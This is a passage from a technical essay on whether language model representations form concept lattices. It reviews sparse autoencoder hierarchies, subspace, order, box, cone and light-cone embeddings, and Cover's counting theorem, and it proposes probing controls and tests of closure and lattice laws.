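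In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared six types of autoencoder on image data, so their results may not carry over to text. For most types, they built the hierarchy after training by checking which units tend to be active whenever another one is. Most of the hierarchies had only two levels. A Matryoshka autoencoder that varies how many units may be active was the exception, with about 1,150 units at the third level or deeper.

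Muchane and colleagues' design guarantees that parents and children are active together, but the resulting hierarchy was not meaningful because children were rarely more specific than their parents. Grandien and colleagues also found a milder form of absorption in all the approaches they could evaluate, in which both units are active but the parent is weakly active when the child is strongly active.

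After Grandien and colleagues removed links that only repeated a longer path, the deepest hierarchy had 3,341 units and 6,170 parent-child links. If each unit had at most one parent, there would be fewer than 3,341 links, so many units must have more than one. A test of meets would need this kind of structure, which WordNet mostly lacks. Some of the links are questionable. For example, one general unit groups swimming pools with billiards tables, probably because CLIP, the model that supplied the vectors, learned from captions that use "pool" for both.

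### Does absorption break inheritance?

In a concept lattice, an instance of a subconcept has all the attributes of the superconcept. Absorption seems to violate this rule, since "short" starts with "S" but does not activate the unit for words that do.

The four animals show what happens to the lattice. Suppose an autoencoder has a unit for each attribute and a fourth one for penguins, which has absorbed "has feathers":

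| | flies | has feathers | swims | penguin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow | × | × | | |
| penguin | | | × | × |
| bat | × | | | |
| trout | | | × | |

This table still yields a concept lattice, and the rule holds within it. The penguin concept no longer lies under "has feathers". But the sparrow and the penguin now have no attribute in common, so their join is the top concept instead of "bird". In the table, everything with feathers also flies. The lattice has six concepts, and all but the bottom one form a tree.

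Absorption therefore means that a unit can be inactive even when the attribute we name it after is present, but it need not affect the hidden states. Chanin and colleagues' linear probe could still detect that "short" starts with "S", and their interventions showed that the model used this information. The reconstruction in the example above also preserves the attribute, because p + c still has a projection of 1 on p. One could recover the missing crosses by measuring the reconstruction's projection on the attribute direction instead of checking whether the attribute's unit is active.

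The problem is common in practice. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* applies formal concept analysis to 36 autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, with 168,964 tokens as objects and the autoencoders' units as attributes. The test concepts are the first letters of tokens, which are strictly nested because every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s". The paper matches each concept to the most selective unit among those active on at least 70% of the concept's tokens.

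Only 0.8% of 58,104 nested pairs kept their order, meaning that the narrower concept's unit was active on a strict subset of the wider concept's tokens. In 39% of pairs, both concepts had the same unit, and in 29%, neither unit's token set contained the other's. For example, the best unit for "tw" tends to be one for "w", because many letter units also respond to a letter in second place. Spelling is not an is-a relation, but the study found similar failures for meanings, with the token sets of weekday units mostly falling outside that of the unit for "time".

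These results also complicate the usual account of absorption, in which a child unit takes over from its parent. Of the absorbing units, 99.99% were incomparable with the general unit, and about half of the tokens that activated them did not start with the letter in question. For example, one unit that absorbed many words from the general "s" unit responds to the fragment "st" but also to "estanding".

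Starting from the units instead of human concepts gave better results. When most of the tokens that activated one unit also activated a wider but still fairly selective unit, the wider unit represented a true superconcept in 70% of cases. For example, a "news media" unit covered units that respond to "Reuters" or "CNN". However, 87% of the narrower units also overlapped in this way with a wide, unselective unit.

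The study also examined meets, which are the sets of tokens that activate two units at once. A simple description fitted 31% of these meets well, compared with 1 to 4% of the sets of tokens that activate one unit but not the other. For instance, a unit for ancient names and a unit for outdated words both activate on tokens such as "ancient" and "fossil". Other overlaps had no apparent meaning. This is some of the most direct evidence about meets in a language model, but it concerns the features of an autoencoder, which depend on how the autoencoder was trained.

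### Relations between attributes and across contexts

Attribute directions can also be related to one another. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) studied 32 scales, such as beautiful to ugly and soft to hard. For each scale, they took ten pairs of opposites and averaged the differences between the hidden states of the two words in each pair. They compared the results with a survey in which 1,750 people rated 360 words.

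Scales that people treat as related have similar directions in Llama and Qwen models. Three dimensions account for over 45% of the variation among the 32 scale directions in Llama 3.2 3B and over 33% in Llama 3.1 70B. If the directions were perpendicular, three dimensions would account for 9%. Editing a word's hidden state along one scale changed the model's ratings of that word on other scales, in proportion to the cosine between the directions. For example, moving "piano" towards "beautiful" should also make the model rate it as "softer".

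Each direction comes from its own list of opposites, so the angles are unlikely to be a by-product of shared labels, as those in Xiong's plot could be. But like the angle between "eat grasses" and "eat plants", they show association, not implication. Even if the directions aren't perpendicular, they can be linearly independent, and then the exact formula for joins still applies.

Context may change which attributes an object has. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared the hidden states of about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt with those in other prompts, such as ones about a word's category or the feelings it evokes. Words moved in different directions, and no single direction explained more than 15% of the variation. If a prompt had moved every word by the same vector, shifting the thresholds would have restored the original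 table of crosses. Because the movements differed, some objects may cross an attribute's boundary while others do not, which would give the same model different concept lattices in different contexts.

The relations between words were more stable than their positions. Hu and colleagues found that 23 models had similar patterns of which words lie close together and which move alike. The pattern of movements in one model predicted movements in another better than a baseline did. But these patterns are symmetric, like cosines, so they don't show which of two concepts is narrower.

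## Which other geometries have meets and joins?

Half-spaces are one way to represent concepts as regions of a space, but there are others. Whatever the kind of region, two concepts have a meet if the overlap of their regions is also a region of that kind. They have a join if some region of that kind contains both and lies inside every other such region.

Two discs in the plane may have no meet and no join. If they overlap, they share a lens-shaped area, and no disc inside the lens contains all the others. For the join, take discs of radius 1 around (−4, 0) and (4, 0). The smallest disc that contains both has radius 5 and is centred on (0, 0). The disc of radius 6 around (0, −3) also contains both, because its centre is 5 away from each of theirs. It reaches up only to (0, 3), while the smaller disc reaches (0, 5). The smaller disc therefore does not lie inside it, and there is no least disc.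 This is a drawback of representing concepts as balls. *Cone Semantics for Logics with Negation*, by Özçep, Leemhuis and Wolter, reports that Kulmanov and colleagues did this in 2019.

If a family of regions includes the whole space, and the intersection of any number of its regions is also in the family, then any two of its regions have a join. The join is the intersection of all the regions in the family that contain both, as with extents in formal concept analysis.

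### Subspaces

A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set through the origin. The meet of two subspaces is their overlap. Their join is their span, the smallest subspace that contains both, which consists of all sums of a vector from one and a vector from the other. Birkhoff and von Neumann based a logic for quantum mechanics on this lattice in 1936, and Widdows and Peters applied it to word vectors in 2003. *Quantum Mathematics in Artificial Intelligence* (Widdows, Kitto and Cohen, 2021) explains that adding vectors is appealing because a sum is "some of each", whereas the intersection of two sets is sometimes too specific and their union too general.

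The lattice of the four animals does not fit into subspaces, however. Any two subspaces U and W satisfy

dim(U ∩ W) + dim(U + W) = dim U + dim W.

In the concept lattice, "flies" and "swims" meet at the bottom and join at the top, and so do the sparrow concept and "swims". If subspaces reproduced these meets and joins, the formula would give "flies" and the sparrow concept the same dimension. Since the sparrow concept lies inside "flies", the two would then be the same subspace, even though the bat belongs to "flies" and not to the sparrow concept.

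Noise causes a more practical problem. A subspace of dimension a in a d-dimensional space is the solution set of d − a linear equations. A vector in two subspaces, of dimensions a and b, must satisfy 2d − a − b equations. If the subspaces are in general position, each equation removes one dimension until none are left, so the overlap has dimension a + b − d when a + b is greater than d, and otherwise contains only zero.

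Suppose that in four dimensions one concept is the plane of all points (x, y, 0, 0) and another is the plane of all points (s, 0, t, 0). Their meet is the line along the first coordinate. If a small measurement error turns the second plane into all points (s, 0, t, 0.01s), the planes share only the origin, and their join grows from three dimensions to four. Inclusion is just as fragile, because any error that tilts the subspace for "bird" out of the one for "animal" breaks the is-a relation. The hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, so two 100-dimensional concept subspaces would almost never share a line if they contained any error.

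One remedy is to count directions as shared if the angle between them is small. In the example, the closest directions of the two planes are about 0.6° apart. But the dimension of the meet then depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses.

An overlap of half-spaces stays nonempty under small errors in the attribute directions if it has an interior point, which lies strictly above every threshold. The sparrow at (1, 1, −1) has a projection of 1 on both "flies" and "has feathers", and its vector has length √3. An error e in an attribute direction changes the projection by at most √3 times the length of e, so the sparrow stays in the meet as long as each error is shorter than 1/√3, or about 0.58. This margin keeps objects in a region but does not provide one-way inclusions between attributes, because boundaries through the origin rule them out.

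### Order embeddings

Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues (2015), in *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language*, gave inclusions some room as well. Each concept has a vector x with no negative coordinates, and the order is

x ≤ y exactly when xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every coordinate i.

Larger coordinates make a concept more specific, and the origin is the top element. A concept's region is the corner-shaped set of all points at least as large as the concept's own point in every coordinate. The meet of two concepts takes the larger value in each coordinate and the join takes the smaller, as Vilnis, Li and colleagues (2018) point out in *Probabilistic Embedding of Knowledge Graphs with Box Lattice Measures*.

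With coordinates for "flies", "has feathers" and "swims", the sparrow is at (1, 1, 0) and the penguin is at (0, 1, 1). Their join takes the smaller value in each coordinate, which gives (0, 1, 0), or "has feathers". Their meet takes the larger value, which gives (1, 1, 1). Xiong's projection profiles need these formulas, but he printed them the other way round. The zeros also avoid the earlier confusion between "bird" and "emu", because a 0 for "flies" covers both things that fly and things that don't.

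Meets and joins made by taking larger and smaller coordinates obey the distributive law, so this lattice can't reproduce the one for the four animals either. "Flies" at (1, 0, 0) and "swims" at (0, 0, 1) meet at (1, 0, 1), where a flying fish would go, instead of at the bottom. Any two corners overlap, so no two concepts can exclude each other.

To train the vectors, Vendrov and colleagues used a penalty that is zero exactly when x ≤ y:

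E(x, y) = Σ max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ)², where the sum runs over the coordinates.

Training reduces the penalty for true is-a pairs and raises it for false ones until it reaches a margin. The model had a 50-dimensional vector for each of 82,192 WordNet concepts and was trained on nearly all of the 838,073 direct and indirect is-a pairs. Its accuracy was 90.6% on 4,000 held-out pairs and as many false ones. Deriving pairs from the training data by transitivity, without any vectors, gave 88.2%, and replacing the penalty with cosine distance gave 84.2%.

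The researchers treated the vectors as free parameters and adjusted them to match WordNet. The result shows that 50 coordinates can represent most of the hierarchy, but it isn't evidence that a model trained to predict text would arrange its vectors this way. The same applies to the box, hyperbolic and spacetime embeddings below.

Vendrov and colleagues came closer to this question in an experiment that started from the fixed output of an image-recognition network. They trained a matrix to map this output into the ordered space and a second network to place captions above the images they describe. Given a caption and 1,000 images, the method ranked the right image first 37.9% of the time, compared with 36.3% for cosine distance. When they placed images above captions instead, the figure fell to 12.3%.

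The direction of the order clearly matters, but the experiment did not produce an exact order because all vectors had length 1, and two such vectors are equal if one is at least as large as the other in every coordinate. Only the relative sizes of the penalties mattered. One could similarly use a matrix to map a language model's hidden states into an ordered space, but the matrix might supply some of the structure.

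### Boxes

Vilnis and colleagues represent a concept as a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. The meet of two boxes is their overlap, or the empty set if they don't overlap. The join is the smallest box that encloses both. Every other box that encloses both also contains the join, whereas a disc that encloses two discs may not contain the smallest disc that does so.

Let "pet" be the box where the first coordinate runs from 0 to 4 and the second from 0 to 3, written [0, 4] × [0, 3]. Let "carnivore" be [2, 6] × [1, 5].

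- For the meet, take the larger of the lower limits and the smaller of the upper limits. This gives [2, 4] × [1, 3], the box for "carnivorous pet".
- For the join, take the smaller of the lower limits and the larger of the upper limits. This gives [0, 6] × [0, 5].

The join has an area of 30, while the two boxes together cover 12 + 16 − 4 = 24, so 6 units of the join belong to neither concept. A deer at (5, 0.5), for example, is in the join but is neither a pet nor a carnivore, so "animal" would be a good name for the join.

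Every box is an intersection of half-spaces, since each lower limit is a threshold along a coordinate direction and each upper limit is one along the opposite direction. A model with such pairs of opposite attribute directions would contain boxes in Xiong's sense. Because the thresholds are separate, one box can lie well inside another, so both meets and inclusions can still hold despite small errors.

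On a line, boxes are intervals, and one line is enough to represent all four animals. Suppose the bat is at 1, the sparrow at 2, the penguin at 3 and the trout at 4, and that "flies" is [0.7, 2.3], "has feathers" is [1.7, 3.3] and "swims" is [2.7, 4.3]. Each interval contains the right animals, and moving any endpoint by less than 0.3 leaves the table unchanged. "Flies" and "has feathers" overlap in [1.7, 2.3], which contains only the sparrow. The join of "has feathers" and "swims" is [1.7, 4.3], which leaves out the bat. In the concept lattice their join is the top, which includes the bat, but here any interval can be a join, whether or not it matches a list of attributes.

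The distributive law can fail for boxes. With the intervals x = [0.4, 0.5], y = [0, 0.3] and z = [0.6, 1], the join of y and z is [0, 1], so x ∧ (y ∨ z) is x. But x overlaps neither y nor z, so (x ∧ y) ∨ (x ∧ z) is empty. Vilnis and colleagues also claim that the law can fail, but their example, x = [0, 0.3], y = [0.2, 0.6] and z = [0.5, 1], doesn't show it. They miscalculate one side, and both sides are in fact [0.2, 0.3].

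They chose boxes mainly to model probability. Lai and Hockenmaier had turned order embeddings into a probability model in 2017 by giving a concept x the probability exp(−Σ xᵢ). The joint probability of x and y is then exp(−Σ max(xᵢ, yᵢ)). The larger of two non-negative numbers is never more than their sum, so the joint probability is never less than the product of the separate probabilities. Learning that something is a plant could therefore never make it less likely to be a dog. A box's probability is its volume, so disjoint boxes have a joint probability of zero. In the example above, the probability that a pet is a carnivore is 4/12, or one third.

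Vilnis and colleagues used the same WordNet test pairs as Vendrov and colleagues:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| transitivity alone | 88.2 |
| order embeddings | 90.6 |
| order embeddings with probabilities | 91.6 |
| boxes | 92.2 |
| boxes, also trained on estimated probabilities | 92.3 |

A box takes twice as many numbers to specify as a point, but doubling the dimensions of the probabilistic order embeddings raised their accuracy only to 91.7%. As in Vendrov and colleagues' test, the questions are about pairs, so the accuracy does not show whether the meets and joins are right.

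A small experiment with 19 invented concepts comes closer to testing meets. After training boxes on single concepts and pairs, Vilnis and colleagues queried combinations of up to four. The probability of a grizzly bear was 0.12 overall, 0.29 for omnivores, 0.30 for brown things and 0.38 for brown omnivores, the meet of those two concepts. They call the answers intuitive but don't give the correct values for comparison. Some inclusions were only approximate. A cactus had a 78% chance of being a plant, so about a fifth of its box lay outside the plant box.

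### Convex cones and negation

All closed convex cones, not just those from a given list of attributes, form a lattice. The meet of two cones is their intersection, and the join is their conic hull. *Orthologics for Cones* (Leemhuis, Özçep and Wolter, 2020) uses this lattice as a logic. The negation of a cone is its polar cone, the set of all vectors whose inner product with every vector in the cone is zero or negative. Negating twice gives back the original cone, and negation reverses inclusion.

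This is a very strict form of negation. If "flies" is a half-space with direction d, its polar is only the ray along −d. A penguin with any feature besides not flying is off this ray, so it counts as neither flying nor "not flying". Xiong's suggestion of crossing the attribute's boundary gives a far larger region.

The logic also lacks some familiar rules. In ordinary logic, something that is an animal, and is also either a bird or not an animal, must be a bird. Suppose that, in a plane, "animal" is the cone of directions from 0° to 90° and "bird" is the cone from 30° to 60°. "Not an animal" is then the cone from 180° to 270°. The two gaps between "bird" and "not an animal" are each 120°, which is less than 180°, so the smallest convex cone containing both is the whole plane. Its overlap with "animal" is "animal", not "bird". Subspaces obey this rule if negation means the perpendicular subspace.

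Özçep and colleagues recover ordinary logic by allowing only axis-aligned cones, in which each coordinate can be any number, any non-negative number, any non-positive number or only zero. A plane has 4 × 4 = 16 such cones, as many as there are logically distinct combinations of two concepts. They proved that a set of statements in the description logic ALC, which has "and", "or", "not" and quantifiers, has a model made of these cones whenever it has any model.

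Axis-aligned cones need many dimensions. The smallest ones, apart from the origin, are the two halves of each axis, so n dimensions provide 2n of them. If k attributes can occur in any combination, there are 2ᵏ complete descriptions, and each needs its own half-axis. That takes 2ᵏ⁻¹ dimensions, or 512 for ten attributes, whereas representing the same attributes as half-spaces takes only ten. Leemhuis and colleagues gave up the distributive law partly so that they could use fewer dimensions.

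Axis-aligned cones can also have fragile meets. In one example from Özçep and colleagues, A is the upper left quarter of the plane and B is the upper right quarter, so "A and B" is the upper half of the vertical axis. Like the meet of two subspaces, it has no interior, so any sideways error moves an object out of A or out of B.

### Hyperbolic cones

Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann (2018), in *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings*, place concepts in a ball of radius 1 in which distances grow without limit towards the edge. The volume of this hyperbolic space increases exponentially with distance from the centre, just as the number of branches in a tree increases with depth. Each point x has a cone that opens outwards and contains its subconcepts. The angle between the cone's axis and its side is

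ψ(x) = arcsin(K(1 − |x|²)/|x|), where |x| is the ordinary distance from the centre and K is a constant.

For K = 0.1, the angle is about 82° at a distance of 0.1 from the centre, 9° at 0.5 and 1° at 0.9. The formula ensures that if y lies in the cone of x, so does the whole cone of y. The is-a relation is therefore transitive, and the cones define a partial order.

In three or more dimensions this order is not a lattice. In three dimensions, a cone meets the edge of the ball in a round patch. If two cones overlap and neither contains the other, their overlap meets the edge in a lens-shaped patch. The overlap is therefore not a cone, and no cone inside it contains all the others, so the pair has no meet. Joins also fail, as they do for discs. In two dimensions the patches are arcs, and the overlap of two cones is again a cone. Some pairs still have no join, because no cone covers more than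 half the ball and points near the centre have no cone. There is therefore no top concept, and two concepts on opposite sides of the centre have no concept above them both.

The cones can still be good at recognising is-a pairs. Ganea and colleagues trained them on all direct WordNet links and some of the indirect ones, then tested them on other indirect links, with ten false pairs for every true one. These are the F1 scores in ten dimensions:

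| Indirect links used in training | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| order embeddings | 43.0 | 69.7 | 79.4 | 84.1 |
| hyperbolic cones | 32.2 | 85.9 | 91.0 | 94.4 |

A model that accepted every pair would score about 17. The scores in the first column are surprisingly low, given that all the indirect links follow from the direct ones by transitivity, so a model that fitted every direct link exactly would have found them all. Either the model didn't fit the direct links exactly, or its regions also included many false pairs. So a geometry that guarantees transitivity is not enough to recover a hierarchy from its direct links.

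### Light cones

Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Meaning*, take their order from special relativity. Each concept is an event with a time and a position in space. X can fall under Y only if X is later than Y by at least the distance between them, so that a signal from Y, travelling at speed 1, could reach X. The events that Y can reach form its future light cone, and those that can reach Y form its past light cone. If every event in X's past light cone counts as a superconcept of X, then "falls under" is a partial order.

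With two space dimensions, the order is the same as inclusion between discs. At a moment T later than all the events, signals from an event at time t have spread over a disc of radius T − t, and one event can reach another exactly when its disc contains the other's disc. Some pairs therefore have no join. The discs at the start of this section give an example, with two concepts at time T − 1, located at (−4, 0) and (4, 0). Both (0, 0) at time T − 5 and (0, −3) at time T − 6 are common superconcepts. These two are 3 apart in space but only 1 apart in time, so neither is above the other, and no other event is below both of them and above both concepts. Joins also fail with more space dimensions, because the same example works with balls in place of discs.

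With one space dimension, the discs become intervals, which do have joins. For events with time t and position x, Y is above X exactly when t + x and t − x are both no larger for Y than for X. This is the order of a two-dimensional order embedding, and the join takes the smaller value of t + x and the smaller value of t − x. For events at time 0 and positions −1 and 1, the values of t + x are −1 and 1, and those of t − x are 1 and −1. The smaller value is −1 in both cases, so the join is at time −1 and position 0.

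Anabalón and colleagues use two space dimensions. Their method gives each concept a random position, then moves subconcepts later in time until every is-a pair in the training data satisfies the condition. This can always succeed if the relation has no cycles, because a concept can be placed as late as needed. But unrelated concepts may also end up in a concept's past light cone. To find a concept's parent, they therefore choose the concept in its past light cone with the smallest spacetime interval from it, which depends on (time difference)² − (distance)². They then repeat this step from the parent to find the next level. The resulting hierarchy is a chain of nearest neighbours, not the full order that the light cones define.

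This first stage recovered about 90% of the hierarchies. The researchers repaired the rest by moving each misplaced concept almost exactly onto the boundary of its parent's light cone, where the interval is close to zero. The final embedding reproduced the hierarchies of 82,115 WordNet nouns without error. The researchers suggest that any hierarchical data set needs at most three dimensions, at least locally. However, they had first reduced WordNet to one parent per noun, which removed the 2,213 entries that have more than one parent and give WordNet its nontrivial meets.

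A smaller test with 1,182 mammal concepts did keep the extra parents, and it again recovered every hierarchy. In this test, a concept has a second parent only if another event lies within 0.000001 of the first parent. An error of 0.00001 could remove the second parent and any meet that depends on it.

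## What evidence would distinguish a lattice from ordinary linear structure?

Researchers built an order into order embeddings, boxes and cones. A language model only learns to predict text, so any lattice in its vectors would have to arise without being built in. Most of the existing evidence fits both a lattice and ordinary linear structure. Xiong concludes that symbolic abstraction is "a structured geometric property of LLMs" rather than an incidental by-product, but ordinary linear structure also explains his results.

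### The rival account

In the ordinary linear account, a model has a separate direction for each attribute, such as "flies" or "has feathers". An analyst chooses a list of attributes, sets a threshold for each, fills in a table and applies formal concept analysis. The lattice comes from this last step, because every such table yields one by Theorem 1.

Both accounts predict that a linear probe can read attributes from hidden states and that tests of is-a relations will give better-than-chance results. If a probe finds that sparrows have nearly all the attributes of birds, comparing their attributes is enough to place "sparrow" under "bird", even if the model never makes this comparison.

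Taken literally, Xiong's hypothesis is the linear account plus an operation on a table, so the two don't compete. They compete only if we add a further claim about the model. One such claim is that attributes constrain each other as closure requires, so that a model that represents an animal as feathered also represents it as egg-laying. Another is that later layers respond to a combination such as "carnivorous pet" as a unit, and not just to "pet" and "carnivore". Below, "the lattice account" means Xiong's hypothesis with at least one of these claims added.

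### How many splits can a flat boundary make?

A probe can separate objects even if their labels are meaningless. *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (Cover, 1965) derives how many points a boundary can separate with such labels. Orhan (2014) gives a short derivation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*.

Let C(p, N) be the number of ways in which a flat boundary through the origin can divide p points in N dimensions into two classes. The points must be in general position, which means that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. Now add another point. Every existing division gives at least one division of the larger set. It gives two if one of its boundaries can pass through the new point, because a tiny tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so this is possible for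 C(p, N − 1) divisions. Therefore

C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1).

Applying this rule repeatedly gives

C(p, N) = 2 Σ (p − 1 choose i), where i runs from 0 to N − 1.

We can convert a boundary with a threshold in d dimensions into an equivalent one through the origin in d + 1 dimensions by appending a 1 to every vector and using its coefficient as the threshold. Four points in a plane therefore have N = 3, and 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of their 16 possible divisions are separable. If the points are the corners of a square, the other two divisions put diagonally opposite corners in the same class.

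Dividing the count by 2ᵖ gives the share of all divisions that a boundary can make. With a threshold, this share equals the probability of getting at most d heads in p − 1 fair coin tosses. The probability is 1 when p is at most d + 1, because there are at most d tosses, and it falls to one half when p is 2(d + 1), which gives 2d + 1 tosses.

The hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions. If they are in general position, a linear boundary can split any set of up to 4,097 of them in every possible way, and any set of up to 8,194 in at least half of the possible ways. Each of Xiong's five domains is below the 8,194 limit.

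- For the 1,009 events, a boundary exists for every possible attribute, including one assigned by coin toss.
- For the 7,342 animals, the relevant number is the chance of at most 4,096 heads in 7,341 tosses. The expected number is 3,670.5 and the standard deviation is 42.8, so 4,096 is almost ten standard deviations above the mean. Fewer than one split in 10²² is impossible.

The share of splits that are possible falls abruptly from nearly all to almost none. Gemma 7B's hidden states have 3,072 dimensions. In that many dimensions, 3,072 heads would be 14 standard deviations below the mean, so almost no random split of the animals would be possible.

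This argument also applies to lattices. Since a boundary can split the 1,009 event vectors in any way, an analyst could choose half-spaces that reproduce any table with 1,009 rows. Every finite lattice is the concept lattice of a table with one row for each of its elements. Even random event vectors can therefore yield any lattice with up to 1,009 elements.

Testing a boundary on held-out objects can show whether it merely fits arbitrary labels. If the labels come from coin tosses, a boundary can be perfect on the objects used to fit it but will be right only about half the time on new ones. A boundary for a real attribute should still work on new objects.

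Real hidden states may be harder to split than Cover's count suggests. Two WordNet entries with the same names have the same vector, so no boundary can separate them. If the vectors hardly vary outside a smaller subspace, some boundaries depend entirely on tiny differences between them. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* reports that semantic information lay in such low-dimensional subspaces in 11 models, and that flat boundaries separated six scientific topics there. Linear readability is common, so finding it in one more domain is weak evidence for a lattice.

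### Control tasks

Researchers who probe models for grammar have faced a similar problem. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed comparing each real task with a control task with random answers. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising the tag for each word. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

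They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |

The first two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the network memorises far better. The linear probe also learned most of the random tags, so linearity alone doesn't prevent memorisation. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

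*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look little like natural language, since they give "love" the same tag everywhere although it can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the shortest message that conveys the labels to someone who already has the vectors. Labels that are hard to learn need a longer message, even if the probe eventually gets them right. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the prompting probe reached 74.48% on random tags, although other tests suggested that it was the most selective probe. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

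Xiong's data need a different control, because each concept appears only once. A random label for "beagle" contains no information about any other concept, so accuracy on held-out concepts would be at chance and the probe would look perfectly selective. A better control would give each family of concepts a random label, for example a cross for every hound and no cross for any sandpiper, and hold out some members of each family. If the members of a family have similar vectors, Cover's argument applies to the families. With 500 families in 4,096 dimensions, a boundary exists for any assignment of labels, and it would also classify most held-out members correctly.

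If random labels scored as well as "can fly", the F1 of about 82% for animal attributes might show only that related animals have similar vectors. If "can fly" scored clearly higher, or also worked on animal families left out of the fit, the model would have a direction for the attribute itself. Xiong doesn't report this control, and a good result would support a lattice and ordinary linear structure equally.

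### Do the readings follow rules?

The two accounts lead to different predictions when the model makes mistakes. Suppose everything with feathers in a table also lays eggs, and the model wrongly marks an animal as feathered. If the attributes constrain each other, the model should also wrongly mark that animal as egg-laying, whereas reading each attribute separately would give it no particular reason to do so.

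A researcher could test this with rules that hold for at least 30 objects in a reliable table. For each rule, they would fit the two attribute directions on separate groups of objects and apply both to a third group. If the rule is that feathered animals lay eggs, they would then count how many of the objects classified as feathered are also classified as egg-laying.

The linear account gives a number to compare this with. Suppose that, of 1,000 held-out animals, 100 have feathers and lay eggs, and another 600 lay eggs but have no feathers. Assume also that each direction classifies 90% of the animals correctly and that the errors are independent.

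- The first direction marks 180 animals as feathered: 90 that are and 90 that are not.
- Of the 90 that really have feathers, the second direction marks 81 as egg-laying.
- Of the other 90, about 60 lay eggs and 30 do not. The second direction marks 54 and 3 of these as egg-laying.

Of the 180 animals, 138 (77%) follow the rule. A result near 77% would favour separate attributes, while one near 100% would favour the lattice account.

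Attributes that often occur together have similar directions, so their errors tend to coincide even without a rule linking them. Invented animals can help separate the effect of a rule from that of co-occurrence. An experimenter can give the model the text "A dax is an animal with feathers. The dax" and measure how far the second "dax" projects on "lays eggs", compared with a text that doesn't mention feathers. The measurement has to use the second "dax" because a left-to-right model processes the first one before it reaches "feathers". The experimenter can then describe the dax as egg-laying and measure its projection on "has feathers".

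If the embeddings encode the rule that feathered animals lay eggs, describing an animal as feathered should raise its projection on the egg-laying direction much more than describing it as egg-laying raises its projection on the feathers direction. If a description only moves the vector by a fixed length along the attribute's direction, the two effects are equal, because both depend on the angle between the two directions.

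Nobody appears to have run either version of the test on hidden states. The closest result is for sparse autoencoders, whose units rarely preserved the order of nested spelling concepts. However, hidden states may still contain attributes that those units miss.

### Is the inferred relation an order?

A graded score such as Xiong's inclusion score may not be transitive, unlike an order derived from a table. It may also place two different concepts under each other, which would violate antisymmetry.

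To run the test, researchers can choose the cut-off on one set of concepts and then score all ordered pairs in another set of, say, 500. They can count the triples in which "A in B" and "B in C" pass the cut-off but "A in C" does not. They can also count the pairs that pass in both directions, leaving out concepts with identical attributes.

Both counts are necessary. With profiles of unit length, the inclusion score for "A in B" depends mostly on A's average projection. In the extreme case it doesn't depend on B at all, and a cut-off might accept "A in B" for every B if A is one of 200 concepts with high averages. The resulting relation is perfectly transitive, because accepting "A in B" means accepting "A in C" too. But it also includes 19,900 pairs in both directions, so it isn't an order. A score that measured only similarity would accept each pair in both directions or in neither.

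If the inclusion score often violated transitivity or produced cycles, that would count against the claim that it recovers an order. A low rate of violations would fit both a lattice and ordinary linear structure, because accurate attributes produce a nearly consistent order on their own. Lin and Ng tested transitivity in BERT, and Liu and colleagues looked for cycles in Llama and other models, but Xiong does not report how often either problem occurs with his score.

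### Laws that hold for any numbers

In every lattice, meet and join must also be idempotent, so a ∧ a = a and a ∨ a = a. They must satisfy the absorption laws too, a ∧ (a ∨ b) = a and a ∨ (a ∧ b) = a.

Xiong's formulas, which take the smaller or larger of two profiles' corresponding entries, satisfy the lattice laws for any numbers. For example, the smaller of 3 and max(3, 5) is 3. Profiles of random vectors therefore satisfy them just as Llama's do, and the laws still hold if the two formulas are swapped.

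When these laws fail, the calculation may again be the cause. For example, the unit-length profiles a = (0.6, 0.8) and b = (0.8, 0.6) have a position-by-position maximum of (0.8, 0.8), which becomes (0.71, 0.71) after rescaling to unit length. The position-by-position minimum of this profile and a is (0.6, 0.71), or (0.65, 0.76) after rescaling. Absorption requires the result to be a, so rescaling breaks the law regardless of the language model.

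The test is informative if we replace each result with the nearest named concept before the next step. For example, if the join of "dog" and "wolf" is closest to "canine", then the meet of "dog" and "canine" should be closest to "dog". We should exclude cases where the first step returns one of the inputs, and compare the success rate with the rate for shuffled profiles. A low rate would be evidence against a lattice of named concepts. A high rate could still occur if the embeddings just encode separate attributes accurately.

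The distributive law gives a sharper contrast, because Xiong's formulas always obey it and the concept lattice of the four animals does not. The lattice breaks the law because of closure, so checking whether a model does too requires testing rules such as "everything that flies and swims has feathers". No one seems to have tested any of these laws on named concepts.

### Categories that overlap

A proper test of meets requires pairs of categories that overlap without either containing the other, such as "pet" and "carnivore". WordNet has few such pairs because it is nearly a tree, so they have to come from a table of attributes. The two categories should share at least 20 members, and each should have at least 20 members that are not in the other.

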